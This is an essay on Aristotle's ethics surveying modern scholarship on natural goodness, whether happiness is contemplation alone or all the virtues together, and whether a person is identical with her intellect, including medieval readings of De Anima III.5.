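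Geach thinks "good" is not ambiguous, even though good knives and good stomachs have quite different features. In the same way, "square of" always means the same thing, even though there is no single number we can multiply every number by to get its square. This explanation is clearer than anything Aristotle says about analogy. Geach adds that we can't sensibly ask whether an event is simply good or bad. Caesar's murder was bad for him as a living organism and good for him as a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. According to *Is anything just plain good?* (Almotahari and Hosein, 2014), Geach and Judith Jarvis Thomson conclude that consequentialism, the theory that we should judge actions by how good their results are, can't be stated properly.

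Geach's own examples make it hard to use his argument against ranking kinds. A small elephant and a big flea both have a volume, and the elephant's is much larger. Likewise, the square of five is larger than the square of two. So an adjective can be attributive and still allow comparisons between kinds. Geach could reply that we know how to measure size and have no such measure of goodness. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the grammar of "good".

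He also admits that it is much harder to explain "good man" than "good knife". We know what knives are for.

### Foot and Thompson on natural goodness

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson tried to explain what makes a good member of a living kind. In "The Representation of Life" (1995), Thompson examined sentences such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". That sentence is true even though most mayflies die long before they breed, so it can't be a statistical claim. It describes how mayflies live, and a mayfly that doesn't live this way is defective.

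In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot added that the feature must matter to the life of the species. Wolves hunt in packs because that is how they get food, so a wolf that eats its share but never joins the hunt has something wrong with it. Foot thought injustice is a defect in a human being in much the same sense, because people can't live well unless they can trust one another to cooperate and keep promises.

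But natural patterns can be ugly. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs already there, and this seems to be part of how lions live. If cruelty had served our ancestors equally well, would a cruel person be a good human being? Foot answers that human good differs from animal good because people act for reasons. She thinks that infertility is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have children need not be. Thompson adds that describing how a species lives is different from explaining how it evolved.

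These replies answer the objection about cruelty but raise another problem. John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason and asks why it should join the hunt. Telling it that wolves hunt in packs would not answer its question. If a good human being is one who acts on good reasons, facts about the species won't tell us which reasons are good, and we still have no answer to the torturer whom the function argument failed to persuade. The account is better at explaining kind-relative goodness. Under it, we judge a wolf by the life of wolves and a human by the life of humans, and we have no common scale for comparing the two lives.

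### Korsgaard on value and creatures

Korsgaard also starts from Aristotle but gives natural goodness a smaller role. In *Natural Goodness, Rightness, and the Intersubjectivity of Reason* (2011), she treats it as material that rational beings can endorse, so her theory needs no values that exist independently of anyone.

Korsgaard argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that ranking humans above other animals makes almost no sense. In *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022), she summarises the reason, which is that everything good must be good for someone and everything important must be important to someone. She calls such value "tethered". On this view, humans can't simply be more important than rabbits; they have to be more important to someone, and a rabbit's own life matters more to the rabbit, just as mine matters more to me. People can enjoy music and science, but these are not good for a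 rabbit, so its life is no worse for lacking them.

Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, traces this value to the animal's point of view. A whetstone is good for a knife because it helps the knife to cut, but the knife has no point of view from which that matters. An animal finds food attractive and danger frightening, and she pursues the one and avoids the other, so what helps her to function becomes something she aims at. Korsgaard concludes that goods worth having for their own sake came into the world with animals.

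In *The New York Review of Books* (2019), Thomas Nagel asks why I should care about what is good for anyone else if all value is value for some creature. Korsgaard takes her answer from Kant. When I act, she argues, I treat my ends as worth pursuing from everyone's point of view, and I can't reasonably do that while denying others the same standing. Many of my ends, such as food, comfort and freedom from fear, matter to me because I am an animal, so other animals must have this standing too. Nagel finds the extension to animals convincing, but notes that some people will reject the idea of absolute value it relies on. Peter Godfrey-Smith's main objection, in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021), is also to the steps taken from Kant, not to their application to animals.

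Korsgaard's view also makes it hard to compare outcomes. Suppose a drug would spare a thousand people great pain and give one mouse a mild headache. She can't say the world would be better with the drug, because nobody receives the total benefit, and she accepts this consequence. She does try to explain why most of us would save a child before a hamster. She suggests that a creature whose self is more unified over time may have more to lose. This explanation compares what the child and the hamster would lose, not how much each matters.

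Korsgaard allows that humans would be more important than other animals if human good were best even from the other animals' point of view, as it might be if everything in the world strove towards it. She dismisses this picture as antiquated. Aristotle doesn't quite hold it, but he thinks that plants and animals reproduce in order to share in the divine as far as they can. He could therefore say that the divine is good from the point of view of every creature that has a point of view. But a trout gains nothing from humans sharing in the divine more fully than it does, so Aristotle would need a further argument to show that people matter more than trout.

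## Is happiness contemplation alone, or all the virtues together?

Aristotle ends the function argument by claiming that the human good is activity in accordance with virtue, and if there are several virtues, in accordance with "the best and most complete". He doesn't say there whether he means one virtue or the whole set. In chapters 7 and 8 of Book X, the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that perfect happiness is contemplation and puts the life of ethical virtue second. Yet most of the work before that deals with courage, temperance, generosity, justice, practical wisdom and friendship, which suggests that a happy life is one of acting well among other people.

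J. L. Ackrill complained in 1974 that Aristotle never explains how to combine these ideas. *From the Dilemmatic Problem to the Conjunctive Problem of Happiness* (Reece, 2023) surveys attempts to explain the conflict. Thomas Nagel thought Aristotle was undecided between two accounts. Martha Nussbaum thought the text contains two theories that Aristotle never meant to put in one treatise, and Jon Moline read the chapters in Book X as a joke mocking the philosopher Anaxagoras. These are explanations of last resort, because Aristotle includes cross-references between Books I and X and begins X.7 by taking up his earlier definition of happiness. Most scholars now look for a single theory.

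### The arguments for contemplation

Aristotle argues in X.7 that if happiness is activity in accordance with virtue, it should accord with the highest virtue, which belongs to the best part of us. He takes this part to be intellect, then argues that contemplation has the features he required of happiness in Book I. Anthony Kenny compared Aristotle to a marriage bureau director who writes down a client's description of the ideal partner and later finds the one candidate who fits it.

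The first reason is that intellect is the best thing in us and grasps the best objects. This assumes that an activity is better when its objects are better. Baker (2021), in *A Monistic Conclusion to Aristotle's Ergon Argument*, thinks Aristotle would also rank an excellent sculpture of a human being above an excellent sculpture of a mouse. Many people would now reject that ranking, and they might also prefer a thorough understanding of mice to a hazy understanding of the stars. The argument has little force for anyone who doesn't already accept Aristotle's ranking of the objects.

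Aristotle also says we can contemplate more continuously than we can do anything else. That is probably false of many people, since a mathematician may tire of a hard proof after two hours and then garden until dusk. The point is also odd coming from Aristotle, who argues against the Platonists that lasting longer doesn't make a good thing better. At most, continuity means we can have more of this good than of others.

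Aristotle's argument from pleasure is not much better. He says that philosophy has marvellously pure and stable pleasures, and that people who know presumably pass their time more pleasantly than people who are still inquiring. But the second claim only compares knowing with inquiring, not with other pleasant activities, such as having dinner with friends. He also holds that a just person enjoys acting justly, so pleasure alone can't set contemplation apart.

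Aristotle next appeals to self-sufficiency. A just person needs other people to treat justly, whereas a wise person can contemplate alone, though he probably does it better with colleagues. Both still need food and shelter. In Book I, however, Aristotle called something self-sufficient if it by itself makes life desirable and "lacking in nothing", and he added that he was thinking of someone with parents, children and friends. By that standard, a hermit who needs very little may still lack a great deal. According to Reece, several scholars think the word changes its meaning between Book I and Book X, while Gasser-Wingate argues that it refers to the same kind of independence in both.

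Aristotle's best argument for ranking contemplation highest is that we love it only for itself. It produces nothing further, whereas we always hope to gain something from practical activity beyond the action. Plato would not have counted this in contemplation's favour, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he says in the *Republic* that the best goods are desirable both in themselves and for their results. Aristotle assumes that whatever we want a thing for is better than the thing itself. Even if he is right, it follows only that a child's life is better than the act of rescuing her, not that contemplation is better than the rescue.

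War is a more convincing example. Aristotle says that nobody chooses war for its own sake, and that a man who made enemies of his friends in order to have battles would seem utterly murderous. Courage is admirable, but we would rather not need it, and the same is true of much justice and generosity. If danger, fraud and poverty disappeared, we would lose many occasions for virtue and have no reason to want them back, but we would still have a reason to contemplate. This gives contemplation priority over virtues that deal with trouble. It is a much weaker reason to rank contemplation above friendship or bringing up children, which people would want even in a world without trouble.

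Aristotle adds that happiness seems to lie in leisure. We work to have leisure, as we fight to have peace, and politicians are busy securing power, honours or the happiness of their fellow citizens. This explains why politics can't be the whole point of life, since citizens must eventually do something with the peace and security it provides. But they might play music or talk to their friends rather than contemplate.

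In X.8 Aristotle adds that contemplation is the activity most like that of the gods. At least for readers who accept his view of the objects of contemplation, his arguments together make a fair case that it is the best single activity. They don't show that happiness consists of contemplation alone, because a life with only the best activity may be worse than a life that also includes others.

### The philosopher and the statesman

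Aristotle's ranking of lives draws on a familiar idea of his time. Roche (2019), in *The Practical Life, the Contemplative Life, and the Perfect Eudaimonia*, observes that both the *Eudemian* and the *Nicomachean Ethics* begin with three lives chosen by people of means, which are devoted to enjoyment, politics and philosophy. Aristotle's example of the first is Sardanapallus, an Assyrian king. Pericles and the lawgiver Solon probably represent the second. Anaxagoras, who lived in Athens for about thirty years as a resident foreigner, represents the third. He fled to Lampsacus after Pericles' enemies accused him of impiety, and the people there honoured his wisdom with a public burial.

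In Book X, Aristotle rejects the life of amusement and ranks the philosopher's life as the happiest, with the life in accordance with "the other virtue" second. Roche takes this second life to be the statesman's. If it were the life of anyone who acts well, Aristotle would be contrasting contemplation with justice and courage themselves, and someone with no moral virtue could be perfectly happy. On Roche's reading, the philosopher gives up high office but still acts justly and generously in private life, and doing so is part of his happiness.

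This would remove much of the conflict between the books. But Aristotle often draws a wider contrast. When he argues for self-sufficiency, he compares the wise person with the just, the temperate and the brave, without mentioning public office. Roche denies that such passages exclude private virtue from the philosopher's happiness. Roche may be right, but only if Aristotle meant something narrower than he wrote.

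Aristotle was a resident foreigner in Athens, with little prospect of a political career there. Jost (2009), in *Theoria, Theos, and Therapeia in Aristotle's Ethical Endings*, quotes David Sedley's suggestion that it is therefore unsurprising that Aristotle followed Plato in ranking intellectual activity as the highest human achievement, above even civic virtue. Jost finds this ranking philosophically disappointing because it seems to change the subject after nine and a half books on human life "in all its richness".

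### The inclusivist reading

W. F. R. Hardie introduced the terms of the modern dispute in 1965, when he distinguished a dominant end from an inclusive one. A dominant end is a single good that comes before everything else, as music does for someone who lives for it. An inclusive end combines several goods, such as music, children and useful work. Hardie thought Aristotle had presented happiness in both ways, and that the two accounts were incompatible.

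Ackrill preferred the inclusive conception and found it in most of the *Ethics*. He compared happiness to a game of golf. Driving to the course only makes the game possible, but putting is part of playing it, and acting justly could be part of being happy in the same way. Ackrill thought happiness included every good worth having for itself, whereas David Keyt limited it to contemplation and virtuous action.

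Inclusivists take "the best and most complete virtue" to be the full set of human virtues. "Most complete" translates a form of *teleios*, which comes from *telos* ("end") and can mean complete, perfect or final. Almost immediately after this phrase, Aristotle speaks of a *teleios* life, where he seems to mean a complete one. He has also just said that the human function is the activity of the part of us that has reason, and that this part includes one that can only obey reason. Ackrill inferred that "the only proper conclusion" concerned the virtues of both the part that reasons and the part that obeys.

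Inclusivists also rely on Aristotle's claim that happiness lacks nothing. If friendship and justice would improve a contemplative life, contemplation by itself lacks something. Aristotle also says that happiness is the most desirable thing when we don't count it as one good among others. If we did, adding even the smallest good would make it more desirable. Inclusivists take him to mean that happiness already contains all the goods that matter. An intellectualist can take him to mean that happiness is the highest good even though adding lesser goods would improve the total. The Greek allows both readings, but the intellectualist must then take "lacking in nothing" to mean only that the life has all it needs to be worth choosing, which is a weaker claim than Aristotle seems to make.

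Other passages favour the inclusivists more directly. In Book V, Aristotle says that just things produce and preserve "happiness and its parts" for the political community, and nearly all commentators take the parts to be virtues or virtuous activities. In Book III, he says that a man with more virtue is happier and so has more to lose by dying in battle. As Reece explains, inclusivists also argue that their opponents can't distinguish virtue from money. We can use money badly, unlike justice, and Aristotle says money matters to happiness because virtuous activity requires it. If justice and money both matter only for the sake of contemplation, it is hard to see why he treats them so differently.

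### The intellectualist reading

On the intellectualist reading, *teleios* means "final", and the most final virtue is theoretical wisdom. Earlier in the same chapter, Aristotle explains that an end is more *teleios* if we want it for itself and never for anything else. He doesn't name the virtue in Book I, but a reader can identify it from Book X.

Intellectualists distinguish happiness, which is the contemplation that makes a life happy, from the happy life, which also contains meals, friends and acts of justice. In his 1989 version of this view, Richard Kraut argues that ethical virtue belongs in such a life because it helps bring about contemplation. Presumably this is because unruly appetites and conflict with others make it hard to think.

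Lear (2004), in *Happy Lives and the Highest Good*, connects virtuous action more closely to contemplation. Lear argues that theoretical wisdom grasps truth perfectly and practical wisdom does so to a lesser degree, so a virtuous choice approximates contemplation, "a sort of contemplation in action", and is worth making for that reason. Roche objects that Lear has almost no direct evidence for this in the *Ethics*, and that the theory would also make carpentry an approximation of contemplation and a kind of happiness, because carpenters reason truly about what to do with their materials. But Aristotle says in the *Politics* that people who practise crafts for a living can't be virtuous or happy.

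Ackrill's argument from the human function troubled even some intellectualists, who admitted that the words about the best virtue didn't follow from what came before. Baker replies that Aristotle is looking for the best thing a human being can achieve. The best thing a poet can achieve is a well-made poem in the best genre, which Aristotle thinks is tragedy. An epic can be an excellent poem without being the best. Similarly, any virtuous activity of reason is an excellent human achievement, and the words about the best virtue add a condition that picks out the best one. Contemplation can be an exercise of reason without including justice, just as a tragedy can be a poem without including a comedy.

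Baker has shown that Aristotle's premises can lead to the intellectualist reading, but he doesn't claim that they require it, because the best virtue might be a single virtue that contains all the others. Baker finds such a virtue in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where Aristotle calls it *kalokagathia*, "nobility-and-goodness", and says that a person who has it must have the particular virtues, just as a healthy body must have healthy parts. But in the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle mentions no virtue that combines theoretical wisdom with justice, and in Book X he treats them as rivals.

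The comparison with poetry also has a weakness. A poem usually belongs to one genre, but the human good takes up a whole life, which is more like a poet's collected works. Someone could agree that tragedy is the best genre and still think Shakespeare's works would be worse without the comedies.

### Happiness in degrees

Baker argues that the human good is contemplation alone, but that other virtuous activity can also count as happiness. Aristotle says that the god's activity surpasses all others in blessedness and that human activities are happy to the extent that they resemble it. Baker concludes that happiness comes in degrees, with the god's contemplation first, then a human life of contemplation, then a human life of justice. He compares this with medicine, which aims at perfect health. Doctors often have to settle for less, but a patient who is only fairly healthy still has some health.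 Baker admits the odd consequence that a person who has lived justly may be happy in a secondary degree without having attained the human good.

In 1999, David Charles argued that contemplation is the central case of well-being and that ethically virtuous activity belongs to well-being because it is analogous to contemplation. Dominic Scott defended a related view the same year, finding two kinds of happiness in Book X, primary and secondary.

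Some of the evidence for two kinds of happiness depends on a word missing from the start of X.8, where Aristotle writes that the life of the other virtue is "secondarily" something. Translators usually supply "happy" or "happiest" from the line before. Reece supplies "proper to a human being" from slightly earlier, and objects that Aristotle doesn't mention two kinds of happiness anywhere else. This objection is stronger against Scott than against Baker, since one kind of happiness can come in degrees. Baker's account seems to fit Book X best, because it takes Aristotle's ranking of contemplation first literally and still allows a just life to be happy.

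### Can contemplation and virtue come apart?

Reece thinks both sides are right, because happiness is contemplation and also has ethically virtuous activities as parts. In *Solving the Conjunctive Problem of Happiness* (2023), Reece uses Aristotle's logic to try to make these claims consistent. Aristotle distinguishes a definition, which gives a thing's essence, from other features that belong to all things of that kind and to nothing else. For example, all and only human beings can learn to read, but that ability isn't the essence of being human. Orna Harari, reviewing the book in *Scripta Classica Israelica* (2024), explains that Reece treats contemplation as the essence of happiness and ethical activity as a feature that belongs to happiness alone. Reece also argues that nobody can contemplate without practical wisdom, because contemplation requires control of the passions and excellent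 use of the practical intellect.

Harari objects that the Greek word for "proper" in X.7 means "one's own", as opposed to foreign, and isn't the word Aristotle uses in his logic for a feature unique to a kind. The comparison with the ability to learn to read also doesn't explain how just actions can be *parts* of happiness, because that ability isn't a part of a human being. Thales and Anaxagoras count against the claim about practical wisdom, since Aristotle uses them as examples of theoretical wisdom but thinks they lacked practical wisdom. C. D. C. Reeve brings the two kinds of wisdom even closer together. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Action, Contemplation, and Happiness*, he holds that they are very similar virtues and that few difficult questions remain about how to reconcile them.

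Matthew Walker's *Aristotle on the Uses of Contemplation* (2018) starts from a biological puzzle. Aristotle says that nature does nothing in vain, yet he seems to regard contemplation as useless, so it is unclear why nature would give us the capacity for it. Walker explained his answer to Richard Marshall in *Contemplating Aristotle on Contemplation*. A crocodile feeds so that it can live a life of perceiving and moving about, but its senses also help it feed by leading it to frogs and birds. The higher power guides the lower one, and the lower one still exists for the sake of the higher. Walker thinks contemplation and practical reason are related in the same way. Contemplation guides practical reason, which governs our appetites, and well-governed appetites help us to eat and reproduce in a healthy way.

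Walker argues that contemplation can do this by showing us the boundaries of the human good. Someone who contemplates the divine intellect sees that she can understand, as it does, but that unlike it she is mortal and has bodily needs. So she learns to give her appetites neither too much influence nor too little. Walker finds support for this in fragments of the *Protrepticus*, a lost work in which Aristotle urged people to study philosophy. He compares the philosopher to a trained doctor, who knows why a treatment works, whereas someone with mere experience knows only that it does.

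On this view contemplation is the happiest part of happiness, and the other parts benefit from it. Walker's account explains why an animal might have such a power, but it overstates the moral benefits of philosophy. A person can learn that she is mortal without philosophy, by going to a funeral. Aristotle doesn't credit Pericles, his model of practical wisdom, with knowledge of the first principles of the universe. Walker replies that most people can have a good but incomplete form of virtue, much as a student can write a good essay that doesn't deserve an A. But Aristotle would then have to count even Pericles's virtue as incomplete.

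### The ruthless contemplator

Suppose a philosopher could cheat an orphan out of her inheritance without anyone finding out. The money would buy him twenty years of leisure, which he would spend contemplating.

Aristotle says in Book I that we do everything else for the sake of happiness. If happiness is contemplation alone, the philosopher seems to have a strong reason to cheat. Some intellectualists have accepted this result. Reece lists John Cooper (1975) and Kenny (1978) among those who admitted that the *Nicomachean Ethics*, as they read it, has immoral consequences. Kraut holds that more contemplation always makes a person better off. He thinks pursuing it usually won't conflict with justice, but he allows that it sometimes can.

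Lear can say that honesty is worth choosing even when it leaves less time for contemplation, because an honest choice approximates contemplation. Inclusivists ask why anyone should choose an approximation when contemplation itself is available. Lear might answer that someone who cheats to gain time for contemplation is mistaken about what is worth doing, which is worse than missing an opportunity. That explains how he reasons badly, but not why twenty years of perfect contemplation wouldn't make up for one such mistake.

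An inclusivist can say that the fraud damages the philosopher's own happiness, because just action is part of it. But if contemplation is the best part, he may still gain more from twenty years of it than he loses through one injustice. The inclusivist therefore needs the further premise that no amount of contemplation can compensate for acting unjustly. Scott's distinction between two kinds of happiness doesn't help, since the better kind is contemplation and justice belongs to the other. Reece would presumably say that a man who robs orphans lacks practical wisdom and so can't contemplate at all, but many brilliant scholars have treated people badly.

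Aristotle would almost certainly condemn the fraud. He says in Book II that some actions, such as theft, adultery and murder, are always wrong, and in Book I that a happy person will never do anything hateful or base. The closest parallel is in *Politics* VII.3, where he rejects the argument that we should seize power by any means because a ruler can perform the most fine actions. He says that no later success can make up for the departure from virtue. If future fine actions can't justify robbery, future contemplation probably can't either, although Aristotle doesn't discuss that case.

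This gives the inclusivist the missing premise. An intellectualist could also accept it, by saying that justice limits how we may pursue happiness without being part of it. But if we do everything for the sake of happiness, it is hard to see where such a limit would come from. The inclusivist reading therefore explains the prohibition better, even though Book X favours the intellectualist one.

Duties to help are harder to settle than the ban on fraud. Suppose another philosopher has promised to spend the summer looking after a sick friend but would rather contemplate. A strict intellectualist who wants as much contemplation as possible would let him break the promise, unless doing so would mean less contemplation overall. On Roche's view, he would keep it, since acting well towards his friends is part of his happiness. Aristotle says in X.8 that the contemplator, as a human being who lives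 with others, chooses to act in accordance with virtue, which supports keeping the promise. But he doesn't say there how much time a philosopher owes to people he has promised nothing. Aristotle evidently thinks a philosopher may decline a political career, and leaves the rest to practical wisdom.

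## Is a person identical with their intellect?

Just after ranking contemplation first in *Nicomachean Ethics* X.7, Aristotle says that a life of it "would be too high for man". In the lines that follow, he first contrasts a human being with the intellect, but then says that the intellect is, more than anything else, what a human being is.

### The passage in Book X

Aristotle first says that a person lives the contemplative life because "something divine is present in him", not in so far as he is human. "Human" must refer here to the whole compound of body, emotion and reason, since Aristotle next contrasts the divine element with "our composite nature". He says that the activity of this element surpasses the exercise of the other virtues by as much as the element surpasses the compound. He adds that if intellect is divine compared with a human being, the life of intellect is divine compared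 with human life.

That a life belongs to the gods does not yet give a human being a reason to live it, just as we have no reason to live under water because fish do. Greek poets had warned against trying to live like the gods. Pindar, for example, told a victorious athlete not to seek to become Zeus, because mortal things suit mortals.

Aristotle rejects the advice to think only of human things because we are human. He says we must, "so far as we can, make ourselves immortal" and do everything possible to live by the best thing in us. Even if it is small in bulk, it far surpasses everything else in power and worth.

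He then gives the missing reason, which is that this element "would seem" to be each person, since it is the authoritative and better part. It would be strange, he adds, to choose the life of something else over one's own. Finally, he repeats an earlier principle that what is proper to each thing is best and most pleasant for it. Since intellect "more than anything else is man", the life of intellect is the best, most pleasant and happiest for a human being.

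"Make ourselves immortal" translates the Greek verb *athanatizein*, and it can't mean that philosophers live longer. Jost quotes David Sedley's remark that it is far from obvious why occasional thinking within an ordinary lifespan should achieve "even a whiff of immortality". Sedley traces the idea to Plato's *Timaeus*, where the goal is to become as like god as possible. On his account, the contemplator resembles a god in her activity but remains mortal.

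I think the phrase "so far as we can" resolves most of this complaint. Aristotle says in *De Anima* that animals and plants share in the everlasting as far as they can by leaving offspring, even though this doesn't keep the individual alive. He may likewise be asking people only to become like the gods. In *Other than Omniscient*, Colaner (2011) compares such ideals to running faster than the speed of sound, which nobody will do, though some runners get closer than others.

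The next chapter, X.8, instead describes human beings as composite. Aristotle calls the virtues of character "human" because they belong to this composite nature: they depend on the passions, and some even seem to arise from the body. Practical wisdom is tied to these virtues, so it is human too. Someone who contemplates is also composite, so he still needs food and, because he lives among others, chooses to act virtuously. The excellence of the intellect is "a thing apart", but Aristotle says no more about it because an exact account would be a bigger task than his purpose requires.

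### Is the best human life not a human life?

In Book I, Aristotle set out to find the human good. If a person contemplates only because of something divine in her, contemplation looks like the good of that divine thing. If she *is* the divine thing, contemplation is her own good, but then it is unclear why Aristotle spent most of the *Ethics* on courage, justice and friendship, which belong to the compound of body and soul. J. L. Ackrill, whom *Eudaimonia or Makarios* quotes, thought Aristotle's theology and his view of human nature made a "broken-backed" account of happiness inevitable.

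Thomas Nagel's *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1972) accepts the paradox. As Houston (2020) explains in *Divinity, Noēsis, and Aristotelian Friendship*, Nagel thinks Aristotle wavers between two accounts of eudaimonia: a comprehensive account, which covers reason, emotion, perception and action, and an intellectualist account, which covers only theoretical intellect. Nagel suggests that on the second account the comprehensive human good "isn't everything and should not be the main human goal", and that people should identify with the highest part of themselves and aim at its good. He admits that this may be an unsatisfactory view of human nature but finds it compelling.

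Houston finds it odd to call a view both unsatisfactory and compelling, and objects that Aristotle would then have failed in his aim of finding the good for human beings. I don't think the combination is so odd. A mathematician might believe that her theorem matters more than her own flourishing, and she might be right. But Aristotle doesn't ask for such a sacrifice, since he says that the life of intellect is best and most pleasant *for man*. Nagel's reading fits the opening of the passage, where Aristotle calls the contemplative life more than human, much better than it fits the end.

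In *Aristotle on Divine and Human Contemplation*, Reece groups Nagel with others under the heading "transhumanism" because they hold that contemplation is proper to the divine and not to human beings as such. Ackrill, who is also in this group, drew nearly the opposite conclusion to Nagel's from the same premise. He took the function argument to be about morally virtuous activity, which leaves Book X as a non sequitur.

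Jennifer Whiting (1988) avoids the paradox by making the human essence composite. On her view, the capacities for contemplation and for moral virtue are both essential to us, and the human function is to exercise them. Gods contemplate but don't keep promises or face danger, and horses do none of these things. The combination is therefore peculiar to humans, although contemplation alone is not. Her account makes the contemplative life a human life and fits X.8 well.

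Reece has two objections. First, many readers take the end of X.7 to mean that a human being is theoretical intellect, which a composite essence would rule out. Second, Aristotle calls contemplation *most* proper to humans and moral virtue proper only in a secondary way, and it is hard to see where this difference comes from if both capacities are equally essential. Whiting could reply that equally essential things need not be equally important. A ship needs a hull as much as it needs a captain, but the captain decides where it goes. This may explain why one part ranks above another, but it doesn't yet explain why one part should seem to be the person.

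Ross's phrase "more than anything else" translates *malista*, which means "most of all" or "above all". Strict identity doesn't come in degrees. The morning star is Venus, and it would be absurd to add that it is Venus more than anything else is. If Aristotle had meant that a person and her intellect are strictly identical, he would have had no reason to write *malista*.

Aristotle uses similar language in *Nicomachean Ethics* IX.8, where he asks what true self-love is. He says that a city seems to be above all its most authoritative element, and so does a human being. When the Athenian assembly votes for a treaty, for example, we say that Athens has agreed to it, though the harbour is also part of Athens. He adds that we call people self-controlled or not according to whether their reason is in control, as though reason were the person. Someone who eats a cake against her better judgement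 may say that she wasn't herself, but she is still the person who ate it.

This seems to me the best reading of X.7, but it weakens Aristotle's argument. If a person were only her intellect, a life devoted to justice would be the life of something else, and choosing it would be strange. But if she is above all her intellect, a life of justice is still her own, though it expresses less of what is most important in her. The argument then supports ranking contemplation first and justice second, as Aristotle does at the start of X.8, but it doesn't support ignoring everything else.

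It is also unclear which kind of reason Aristotle identifies with the person. In IX.8 it is clearly practical reason, since it controls what someone does, but in X.7 it is the intellect that contemplates. Calling the intellect "authoritative" makes sense if it directs action, but contemplation does not direct action. Aristotle needs to argue either that one intellect both contemplates and decides, or that a person is the contemplating part more than the deciding part, and he does neither here.

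John Cooper changed his mind about how far Aristotle identifies a person with their intellect. According to Jost, in 1975 he thought the *Nicomachean* ideal suited someone who identifies himself wholly with his intellectual capacities and refuses to accept his physical and emotional ones as essential to what he is. In 1987 he argued that living the best life involves recognising the value of human reason "in all its aspects and functions". By 2004 he again read Aristotle as making contemplation the dominant end, though this reading was less threatening to morality than his first.

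Jost also points out that, at the end of the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle doesn't tell anyone to become immortal. People remain compounds with irrational tendencies to manage, and the best standard is to be aware of the irrational part of the soul as little as possible while contemplating and serving the god.

### The intellect that alone is deathless

If a person is above all her intellect, it matters whether the intellect dies. Aristotle discusses this question in *De Anima* III.5, a short and obscure chapter on which Franz Brentano wrote nearly five pages of commentary for each line of Greek. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Active Mind of De Anima iii 5* includes a full translation of the chapter.

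Aristotle says that throughout nature we can distinguish the matter, which is potentially all the things of some kind, from the cause that produces them, as a craft shapes its material. He argues that the same difference must exist in the soul. One intellect becomes all things, and another makes all things, as light turns potential colours into actual ones. Suppose a geometer looks at a drawing of a triangle. In the dark, the ink would still be there, but she would see no colour. Similarly, the drawing contains something she could understand. Roughly, the active intellect makes it actually intelligible, and the passive intellect receives it.

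The active intellect is separate, unaffected and unmixed, and its essence is activity. It does not alternate between thinking and not thinking. Once separated, it alone is "deathless and everlasting", but "we do not remember", because the active intellect is unaffected while the passive intellect is perishable. Aristotle's closing clause may mean "without this nothing thinks", but "this" could refer to either intellect, and "nothing" could be the subject or the object of "thinks".

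The active intellect never stops thinking, which suggests that it is divine, since humans sleep. But Aristotle places the distinction between active and passive intellect in the soul, and earlier in *De Anima* he leaves open whether the intellect is separable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can't tell from the wording whether the chapter is about the human mind or the divine one, and readers tend to choose the interpretation that makes Aristotle more admirable to them. Reece (2024), in *Theophrastus on Intellect in Aristotle's De Anima*, lists the main candidates for the active intellect as the unmoved mover, some other cosmic principle, and a power of the human soul.

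Alexander of Aphrodisias, who taught Aristotle's philosophy around AD 200, identified the active intellect with God. According to the introduction to Aquinas's *De Unitate Intellectus Contra Averroistas*, Alexander placed the passive intellect in the individual soul, which perishes. On this reading, nothing of the individual survives death, though God goes on thinking as he did before that person was born. Alexander can take literally Aristotle's statement that the passive intellect is perishable, and he can keep the theory that soul is to body as shape is to wax. Aristotle's words "in the soul" are awkward for him, but the comparison of the active intellect to light helps, since the light by which we see is not a part of us.

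Averroes (1126–1198), a philosopher and judge from Muslim Spain, went further in his *Long Commentary* on *De Anima*. According to Taylor, Averroes held that humans understand only by means of two transcendent entities, the Agent Intellect and the Material Intellect, which all humans share. Each person contributes images from her own senses and memory. The view is attractive because when a teacher and a pupil both understand a theorem, they seem to grasp one truth, not two similar ones. The shared intellect is eternal, but the images die with the person who had them. Averroes takes the "passive intellect" that perishes to be the individual's powers of imagination, so again nothing of the individual survives.

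The theologian Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274) attacked this theory for much of his career, beginning, according to Taylor, in a work of 1252–1257. His main objection in *De Unitate* starts from the fact that this individual human being understands. If a shared intellect understands by using images in Socrates, then the intellect is thinking and Socrates is not. He is like a wall, which doesn't see anything when someone sees its colour. An Averroist might answer that the intellect needs Socrates's images, but an eye needs the wall's colour too. I find this objection very hard to answer.

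Aquinas therefore makes the active intellect a power of each person's soul. He thinks the intellect that receives forms is also immaterial and imperishable, so he has to explain Aristotle's perishable "passive intellect" as something in the sensory part of the soul, much as Averroes did. On his reading, the individual's own soul survives death, with its intellect and will but without the senses. But he denies that the surviving soul is the person. "My soul is not I", he writes in his commentary on Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, and he adds that if only the soul reaches salvation, no human being does, so the body must rise again for a person to be saved.

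Aristotle makes a similar point in *De Anima* I.4, where he says it is better to say that the human being pities, learns or thinks with the soul than that the soul does these things. He also says that memory and love belong to the compound and cease when it perishes. So even if Socrates had an intellect of his own that lasted forever, it would not remember his trial or care about his friends, and it is difficult to see why Socrates should look forward to its future as his own.

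### Becoming a god

Two passages on friendship deal more directly with what a person can gain by becoming something higher. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.7, which discusses friendships between unequals, Aristotle says that friendship ends when the distance between two people becomes too great, and that this is clearest with the gods, who surpass us in every good. This raises a puzzle about whether friends, who wish each other the greatest goods, would wish each other to become gods. Being a god would seem to be one of those goods, but a friend who became a god would no longer be a friend, and so would no longer be a good thing to have. The question was less far-fetched for the Greeks, who believed that Heracles had become a god after his death.

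Aristotle says that if we wish good to a friend for his own sake, the friend must remain the sort of being he is, whatever that may be. We will therefore wish him the greatest goods "only so long as he remains a man". The reason is not just that we would lose him. A good can benefit the friend only if he still exists to receive it, and Aristotle evidently thinks a human being could not survive becoming a god. He adds that perhaps we do not wish our friends all the greatest goods, since each person wishes good to himself most of all.

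In IX.4 Aristotle applies the same thought to oneself. A good person wishes good things for himself and wants to go on living, but nobody would choose to have every good on condition of becoming someone else. A person wants good things "only on condition of being whatever he is". Aristotle remarks that a god already possesses the good. That doesn't benefit me, and I still wouldn't benefit if I disappeared and another god took my place.

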